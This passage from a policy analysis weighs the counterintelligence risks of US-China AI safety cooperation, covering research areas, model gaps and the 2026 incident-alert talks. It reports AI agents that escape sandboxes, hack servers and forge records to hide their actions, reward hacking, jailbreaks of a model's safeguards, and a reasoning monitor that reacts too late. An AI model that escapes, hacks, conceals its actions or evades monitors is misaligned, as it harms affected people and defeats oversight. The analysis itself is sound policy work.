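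Co-authorship is also a slow measure, because, as *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out, a joint paper appears some time after the policy that encouraged or discouraged it. The effect of the National Science Foundation's new ban will therefore take a while to show. A list of authors also doesn't show what they shared. A Chinese statistician who checked one calculation and a Chinese engineer who had an account on an American company's servers would each count as one co-author.

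### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which areas of technical safety research rivals could safely work on together. They considered four risks.

One risk of joint research is that it makes AI more capable everywhere, including in ways that could be dangerous. Another is that it helps the rival more than one's own side, which is more likely when the rival is behind and has more to learn. A project could also expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For example, researchers may need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to it. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

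They then rated four areas of research against each risk:

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a partner a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
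| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Confirming a claim does not usually improve the system, and the two sides can agree to check only properties both already know about. The main worries are that hardware checks may require knowledge of how the chips work, and that a country helping to design a check could build in a secret way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

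Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about when a risk is too high. They got the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue produced something similar, a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in an annual essay contest, calls the glossary the dialogue's most tangible output. The risk with protocols is political, since countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

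There is probably enough agreement to write more protocols. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones. RAND adds that the United States could learn from China on incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations required in some form as of January 2025.

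Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A cluster of chips that two countries buy for safety experiments can also train dangerous models, and connecting it to existing systems may reveal how those systems work. Bucknall and colleagues see one advantage in sharing, since each side has a better chance of noticing what the other is doing. Software for running tests is much less risky than a cluster. Britain and Singapore have each developed such software, and an international group of government AI safety institutes has used both in a joint exercise.

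Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. To find a model's upper limit, testers need techniques for getting the best performance out of it, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Before anyone published it, that four-word instruction would have been a valuable secret. Tests for biological or cyber weapons also draw on specialist knowledge that a government may not want to share, while tests for false or biased answers usually don't.

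Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, without advising against the other two. Their ratings are expert judgements and do not show how often joint projects have leaked. One of the two lead authors also works for the Safe AI Forum, whose Venice dialogue had already suggested cooperating on verification. The reasons behind the ratings are still mostly convincing, but a group of counterintelligence officers might have rated the same areas differently.

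### How a low-risk project could still leak

Suppose the two governments agree to limit the number of AI chips in certain data centres, and each lets the other's inspectors check the number that the owner has declared. To count the chips, an inspector has to walk through the building, where she can see how the machines connect, how the owner cools them and where the security cameras are. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors could learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities in this way. Some of what she sees might also be commercially valuable. The trade secrets that Linwei Ding took from Google, for example, included designs for a network card and for the machines that hold the company's chips.

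Inspections can be designed to limit what an inspector learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity, the aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. A data-centre inspector could similarly use a device that reports only a count, though both sides would have to be convinced that the device worked as claimed. Scientists can do much of the research on such devices without entering a working data centre, for example by testing a prototype on ordinary chips in a university laboratory. This is one reason joint research on verification is safer than verification itself.

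Even joint work on a protocol can reveal a company's progress in AI. Imagine that an American and a Chinese engineer are drafting a rule that companies must report any AI agent that copies itself to another computer without permission. The American reasonably asks for an exception for copies made during internal tests, but her Chinese colleague may now suspect that her company's agents have already copied themselves this way. He would then have gained insight into its progress from a project with the lowest rating on all four risks. The ratings do not cover this sort of disclosure very well, because Bucknall and colleagues define sensitive information as information about strategic technologies other than AI.

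Judging individual projects therefore makes more sense than judging whole areas. A test for biased answers that uses public models is probably safer than a verification project that needs unpublished chip designs, even though evaluations are rated worse than verification overall.

### Three ways safety research makes AI more capable

RAND describes three ways in which safety research can have capability externalities.

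Some safety methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also help developers build better products. The people who rate a model's answers can make it safer by rewarding polite refusals to help build a bomb, or more useful by rewarding clear explanations. RAND adds that the raters could equally reward answers that follow Communist Party ideology.

This example shows that a method can be dual-use without being secret. The basic technique has been public for years, and researchers at Peking University published their own version, *Safe RLHF*, in 2023. Explaining the basic method to a Chinese scientist today would give away nothing. A company might still want to protect details such as which answers it asks people to rate and how it discards bad ratings.

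A developer can also repurpose safety research. A good test of whether a model can break into computers needs realistic tasks and automatic scoring, and a developer needs the same things to train a model to do it. The model attempts each task many times, and the training strengthens whatever worked. Partners can reduce this risk by keeping the tasks private. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments in which one side can run a test on a model without seeing the test data.

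The third way is through insight. Research on mechanistic interpretability aims mainly to make models safer, but according to RAND, its discoveries have in a few cases inspired designs that made models more efficient without making them safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to the best chips.

One such discovery is easy to trace. In 2022 *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, examined how language models pick up patterns from the text they are reading. It described small components, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned "Maria Lindqvist", an induction head helps the model write "Lindqvist" after the next "Maria".

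Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper on state space models. These models can process long texts with less computation than the standard design, but they were worse at language. The researchers used a simple test based on induction heads to find out what the models could not do, then designed a new component, H3, that could do it. H3 brought the models' language performance much closer to that of the standard design.

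A careful agenda could not have removed this risk, because Olsson and colleagues were studying existing models and had no new design to hide. But both groups published their work, so Chinese researchers could read it without knowing the authors. The only advantage a Chinese partner would have gained from a joint project was seeing the findings some months earlier.

### Whether China would find the same results anyway

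RAND argues that a few months' lead could matter, which is compatible with its concession that Chinese researchers would probably find most of the same secrets on their own. If China would find a method by itself in six months, a leak today saves it six months at most. This limit on the time saved in the formula for marginal intelligence value gets lower as Chinese laboratories get closer to American ones.

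By late 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were fairly close to the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score for general ability 93 days earlier. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months from January 2026 onward.

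The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimates it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

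All these figures depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. For the same reason, the shorter estimates could understate how far Chinese models lag, though the exact numbers may have changed since.

According to the China Focus essay, DeepSeek's January 2025 release matched the best Western models and confirmed that neither country could keep a lasting monopoly. By Raschka's measure, the model was 130 days behind when it came out. The essay is probably right that no lead is permanent, but 130 days is long enough for RAND's argument to apply.

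Cybersecurity shows most clearly how much a few months can matter. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. If a leak had let Z.AI reach these abilities one month sooner, the defenders would have lost about a fifth of their head start.

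Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and had an interest in showing that its own cautious release was worthwhile. Their account also partly supports the view that secrets don't last, because Z.AI caught up in five months even though Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, which would have made that model hard to distil. American agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling two other American models, so it may have learned from those, but nobody has suggested that it needed a scientific exchange.

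Chinese companies work on the same safety problems as American ones. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation, covered DeepSeek's methods for stopping AI agents from reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The American engineer in the Singapore example was explaining her team's solution to much the same problem. DeepSeek might develop the same data filter independently, or it might already have something better, in which case she would learn from the exchange.

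### What secrecy buys

The three-month gap reflects differences in chips, money and skilled staff as well as American companies' secrets, and distillation has probably narrowed it, so it does not measure what those secrets are worth. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models by Raschka's count, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon may not have been aiming for the highest possible score, but its engineers can talk freely to people at other American companies, and that evidently was not enough for Ergo to match those companies' models.

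The public gap can also understate how long a secret lasts, because it starts when a company releases a model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In a hypothetical case, an American company discovers a training method in January and releases a model that uses it in May. A Chinese company working without help matches the model in August, three months after the release but seven months after the discovery.

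Suppose that somebody explains the method to the Chinese company, which then needs two months to build a model with it. If the company hears in February, it has the model in April, four months earlier than it otherwise would, and beats the American company to a release. If it hears in June, it saves no time, because it would have had a model by August anyway.

Researchers can discuss a released model with much less risk than one still in training, and a company can use this difference to decide when its staff may join a project. Waiting several months before discussing a new method would remove much of the danger. The wait would have to be longer if a rival could not work out the method from the released model, as with a filter that leaves no obvious trace in the model's answers.

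### Published work and company methods

Chinese and American researchers use each other's published AI work whether or not they write papers together. Across science as a whole, Chinese researchers are far more likely to cite American work than Americans are to cite Chinese work, according to *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026). WIRED analysed NeurIPS papers for its article *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*. It found that 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions featured the transformer, a design that Google researchers invented and most language models now use, and that 63 papers with American authors featured Qwen, a Chinese model. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told WIRED that the two countries' AI ecosystems are "inextricably enmeshed" and that both benefit.

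A joint paper is therefore certain to disclose its findings, but it usually gives the rival very little. If a method would save a Chinese laboratory three months, and there is a 2% chance that the laboratory would have missed it had an American published it alone, the expected saving is three months × 100% × 2%, or 0.06 months (about two days). The expected saving in the earlier example of engineers discussing unpublished training work was higher, at 16 days, because the rival had few other ways to learn the method.

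Most AI safety research comes from people who know few company secrets. According to ETO, Carnegie Mellon University produced 646 articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 and Tsinghua produced 588, compared with 326 from Microsoft and 162 from the Chinese company Tencent. But professors also advise companies, and students spend summers working for them. A student who spent last summer on an unreleased model may know more secrets than his professor, so a university should ask about company work before it approves a project.

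The partner's independence is a separate problem. China Focus points out that a Chinese network for AI safety research, formed in 2025, includes two agencies with direct government ties, and that Western researchers may be unable to tell whether a Chinese co-author's views are his own. This creates a risk of government influence on joint policy papers. The risk matters less for technical results that other scientists can reproduce.

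Some joint safety work could protect Americans directly. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse between 64% and 100% of the time. Criminals could use that model against American hospitals or banks, so the United States would benefit if Z.AI improved the model's safeguards. American companies would lose little by sharing published ways to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Better safeguards would not solve the whole problem, because people who download an open-weight model can retrain it to remove them.

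A sensible joint project would use public models and data, keep its code on a server that no company on either side owns, and close guest accounts when the work ends. Its members would agree at the start to publish everything, so that nobody had a reason to bring in a method that an employer wanted to keep secret. Company researchers could still join, but a company should run an experiment alone if it requires the company's unpublished filter.

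## The 2026 government talks on AI

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began discussing an arrangement in which each would warn the other about serious AI accidents. A joint research project can keep company secrets out by using only public models, but this is harder with accident warnings because many serious accidents happen inside companies, with models that nobody outside has seen.

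### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that he and President Xi had agreed to hold official talks on AI, the first since the Geneva meeting of 2024. The announcement gave no agenda, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. By July Washington had still not issued a matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out.

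On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue and said it was part of the two countries' trade consultations (Yicai, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). The trade negotiators, like the diplomats in Geneva, probably had few technical secrets to reveal.

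China accepted within a week. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI.

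In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary did not list this. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention the incident channel. As of 24 November, the next round of the dialogue was still due that month, according to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), and the two presidents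 expected to meet in Miami in mid-December.

The governments have agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, at least on paper. Bessent also expects an exchange of testing practices, but so far that is only his expectation. American officials have suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, but neither government has announced an agreement on this.

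An espionage scandal overlapped with the talks. In November the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that any secrets were compromised. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Huang resigned before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the matter did not come up there. If the suspicion is right, rules for official exchanges would not have covered the contact, because it was a private relationship.

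### What an incident notice would reveal

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) had already proposed an incident line soon after the Geneva meeting, mainly to prevent misunderstandings. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose centre runs the dialogue with Brookings, warned that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other.

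The governments have not publicly said who would staff the line, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also have not said how much information a notice should contain, and the counterintelligence risk depends mostly on that.

In a hypothetical case, an American company discovers that an AI agent has escaped its test environment and reached the internet. The agent is breaking into servers that run a common file-transfer program, including some in Chinese hospitals. The company tells the US government, which has to decide what to tell the Chinese government.

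A minimal notice would give the time, the kind of harm, the systems at risk and a contact. A detailed notice would add the model, the agent's task, the stage of training and how the company detected the incident. Suppose the agent escapes while working on a programming task meant to last a week. The model is unreleased and halfway through training, and a program that monitors the agent's written reasoning raises the alarm only after the escape.

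| Detail | What it tells a rival about the company | What it adds to China's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Almost nothing | Hospitals know which records to check |
| Kind of harm | Its agent can break into servers by itself | Officials know that this is an accident and what to look for |
| Systems at risk | Which program the agent can defeat | Hospitals can disconnect the right servers |
| Contact | Who handles alerts | Officials can ask whether the agent has stopped |
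| Model | A new model exists and is ready for serious tests | Very little during the emergency |
| Task | The company is trying to build agents that work for a week | Very little |
| Stage of training | The model can already do this halfway through, and when it might be released | Some warning that a stronger version is coming |
| How the company noticed | It monitors written reasoning, and the monitor reacted too late | Chinese developers can check their own monitors for the same weakness |

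The first four details give the hospitals most of the help they need that night. The other four mostly give insight into progress, and the last could also help someone build an agent that evades the monitor.

Even the minimal notice reveals that an American company has an agent that can escape and break into servers, though a rival might soon learn that from the news. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face and forged records to hide what they had done. OpenAI and outside researchers had described the incident publicly by early September, so an alert in July would have informed China at most about two months before the public.

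A government sends a notice on purpose, so the chance of disclosure in the formula for marginal intelligence value is 100%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the minimal notice would save a Chinese laboratory three days, with a 30% chance that the laboratory would not have learned the same thing from the news. The expected saving is about one day. If the detailed notice would save it a month, with a 60% chance that the details would otherwise have stayed secret, the expected saving is 18 days.

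There are two good arguments for including more detail. One is that Beijing might not believe a bare statement that the attack was an accident. Washington could address this by sending evidence that the hospitals can compare with their own records, such as the internet addresses the attack came from. That would be more convincing than a description of the model, which nobody in China could check.

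The other argument is that developers can't prevent the next accident without knowing why the monitor reacted too late, and that an escaped Chinese agent could harm American hospitals too. But they don't need to know that night, so the company could fix its monitor and publish an account a few months later, once it has released the model and the training stage no longer matters. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to send an alert and a common understanding of how to respond. They could settle both without exchanging information about any particular model.

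Keeping the notice short would not prevent elicitation in the conversation that follows. A Chinese officer might reasonably ask how long the agent had been running, since a longer run could mean more victims, but the answer would also show how long the company's agents can work without help. The American on the line should therefore be someone who knows how to contain a cyberattack but not how the company trains its models. That person could pass the question to the company, which would have time to decide whether the hospitals needed the answer.

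Too much disclosure to Beijing could also make the American government less well informed. If companies expect the government to forward everything they report, they may report less, or delay reporting until their lawyers have removed the useful details. A firm limit on what the government shares would give them less reason to withhold information.

The line might also go unused. In 2023, when a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line set up for crises, and China's military did not connect the call. In 1999 American officials could not reach Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on the two countries' talks about military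 encounters at sea. The people at each end would then at least know each other before an emergency. The meetings would also give an intelligence officer more chances to get to know the American staff, so those staff would need the same preparation as scientists who travel to China.

### Asking companies to share information

The American idea of having companies share information would lead to more frequent exchanges than an incident line, because attempted cyberattacks are much more common than escaped agents. An anonymous source made the idea public on 5 September in The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, but did not say which companies would take part or what they would share.

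Three days later, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. In June, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of using Anthropic's Fable model to help build K3. China rejected the agencies' accusation as groundless. Washington planned to complain about distillation in the same talks, so it could have asked American companies to send security information to businesses it had just accused of copying their models.

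The risk of sharing information about AI misuse with Chinese companies depends on what American companies send. If an American company found a customer using its model to write a program that steals passwords, it could send Chinese companies a copy of the program and the addresses of the servers it contacts. The Chinese companies could then block the attack, but they would learn almost nothing about how the American company builds its models.

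The company could also explain how it caught the customer, for example by noticing that 50 new accounts had used the same payment card and sent requests at regular intervals. This would help other companies find similar customers. But companies probably use some of the same clues to detect distillation through proxy accounts, so the explanation would also teach a distiller what to avoid. American companies should withhold this explanation, at least while the accusations stand.

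Leaving out the six accused companies would not work well either. They make some of China's strongest models, which criminals are likely to use, and their engineers are best placed to notice some attacks first. Sharing a narrow type of information with all the leading companies would make more sense than sharing everything with a few that Washington trusts.

American companies would also want something in return. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to a Concordia AI count cited by Jewish World Review. The other five may have run tests, but without published results, an American company would find it harder to judge whether it would get anything useful back.

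Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the incident proposal left out private companies, and doubted that it would reduce competition between them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wants governments to draw on companies' technical knowledge while remembering that companies have their own interests. For instance, an American company might exaggerate the danger of sharing a safety test because the test would help a competitor.

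### Who would staff and vet the exchanges

Neither government has a single agency in charge of the most advanced AI. Asia Society describes a gap between the agencies that understand the models and those with the authority to make decisions about them.

The largest group of US government experts on testing advanced models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model. Any serious technical exchange would need CAISI's staff. They would need particularly careful preparation, because someone who tests several companies' models before release could reveal each company's progress.

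The NSA has the expertise to vet what CAISI's staff plan to say, and Asia Society expects it to insist on a major role in assessing models. But it is an intelligence agency, so sending its officers to the talks would give Chinese officials an obvious reason to treat the meeting as espionage. The officers could instead do the vetting from Washington. If the talks turn to nuclear or biological weapons, the Energy Department would probably join, since its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

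American policy on testing may conflict with Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices. In June President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities. The test is classified partly because publishing its thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. CAISI's staff could not discuss it in such an exchange, though they could still discuss general matters, such as how many times to repeat a test or how to check that a model has not already seen the questions.

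China's foreign ministry represents the country in international AI talks, but it lacks technical staff and relies on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing could supply scientists. Both Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. The association does not test models itself, so CAISI has no direct Chinese counterpart. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

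The MSS and the police ministry hold much of China's expertise in cybersecurity. They may never appear at the talks. Asia Society notes that the more powerful parts of the Chinese system often stay out of sight while diplomats do the talking, so American officials should assume that the MSS will read whatever they hand over. This would matter more for an account of how an unreleased model behaves than for a list of affected servers.

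Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. They have a point, since a tester can learn only so much from a company's description. But officials in Washington could easily see a request for access as an attempt to get American technology. A request from a scientist who wants a better test may look exactly like one prompted by China's Ministry of State Security, so the Americans need a rule that doesn't depend on guessing the motive. They could offer access only to models already on sale.

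The nuclear laboratories' programme in the 1990s is a simple precedent for vetting, since an interagency group approved every subject in advance. The governments named no such group for AI in their brief statements in September. Setting one up before the first technical meeting would be easier than working out afterwards what someone should not have said.

### What Washington would learn

Former American officials argue that talks also give the United States intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export-control matters at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that talks show where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. Chow reported that Chu asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

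Her argument is reasonable, but a Chinese official could make the same one. If Americans want to judge China's progress, for instance through a frank discussion of which safety tests its models fail, they will usually have to discuss their own models in a similar way. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has said that exchanges on incidents and testing methods must be reciprocal, and that China would not simply submit to American reviews. Chu's remark about exploiting weaknesses also gives Chinese officials a reason to send people who know very little.

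The two sides might not gain equally. In June Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead (Guancha's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026)). If he is right about the American lead, a hint about methods is generally worth more to China. But American companies publish a lot about their models, and journalists report on much of the rest. China restricts its experts' travel and reveals little about how officials make decisions, so Americans may find it hard to get comparable information about China outside the talks.

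The United States therefore has the most to gain from talks about policy and intentions, such as who in Beijing would decide to shut down a dangerous model, and the most to lose from talks about how models are trained. An agenda of incident procedures and government responsibilities suits American intelligence interests better than an exchange between engineers. However, a rule that applies only to American engineers would not last long.

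Even a delegation with good access can be misled, as Hecker's was in 1994. A Chinese delegation could describe its safety rules accurately and leave out a military project that does not follow them.

### What experts think the talks should seek

Before the Washington summit, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled 13 experts for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six had worked on unofficial AI safety dialogues. Each expert rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5, once for how likely government talks were to make meaningful progress and once for how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

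Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of progress. One was nuclear risk, on which the two governments had reached an agreement in 2024. The other was using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

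When Kimmel combined the two scores, four topics ranked near the top: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state groups; and nuclear risk. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group that shares simple information and moves gradually to closer cooperation.

The poll covered only 13 people, all Kimmel's contacts or referrals, so it can't show what experts in general believe. The gap between the groups is still plausible. Former officials have seen talks collapse over unrelated disputes, while people who choose to work on AI dialogues probably expect them to achieve something.

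The poll did not cover how much each topic might help Chinese intelligence, so a high score does not mean a topic is safe. Officials can discuss human control of nuclear weapons without describing how anyone trains a model. Controls on biological risks are harder to discuss safely, because the tests can contain dangerous knowledge. Repairing open-source software would benefit both countries, but a list of unrepaired flaws would also show ways to attack American companies. The two sides could reduce that danger by reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers first.

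Some critics, whose views Kimmel summarises, think China will use the talks to look responsible and delay any real change. They point to poor enforcement of earlier promises. In 2015, for example, the two governments agreed not to hack for trade secrets to benefit their companies, but the agreement soon failed. Kimmel accepts much of this but thinks the two countries can still cooperate on dangers they both face. An accurate warning about an escaped AI agent would be useful even from a government that had broken a promise not to hack.

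Analysts disagree about how far the talks should go. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against any enforceable limit on American companies. MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) calls for the two sides to build a common understanding before negotiating specific outcomes. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and recommends that the governments consider sharing AI research and slowing the development of the most advanced models.

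More ambitious goals would require the two sides to share more information. A crisis line can work with just four facts and a telephone number. Under an agreement to slow down, each country would have to check that the other's companies had complied, using evidence that included how much computing power they were using and what they were training. This is progress insight, which American companies now try to keep from China. The US government would have to hand some of it over to get the same from Beijing.
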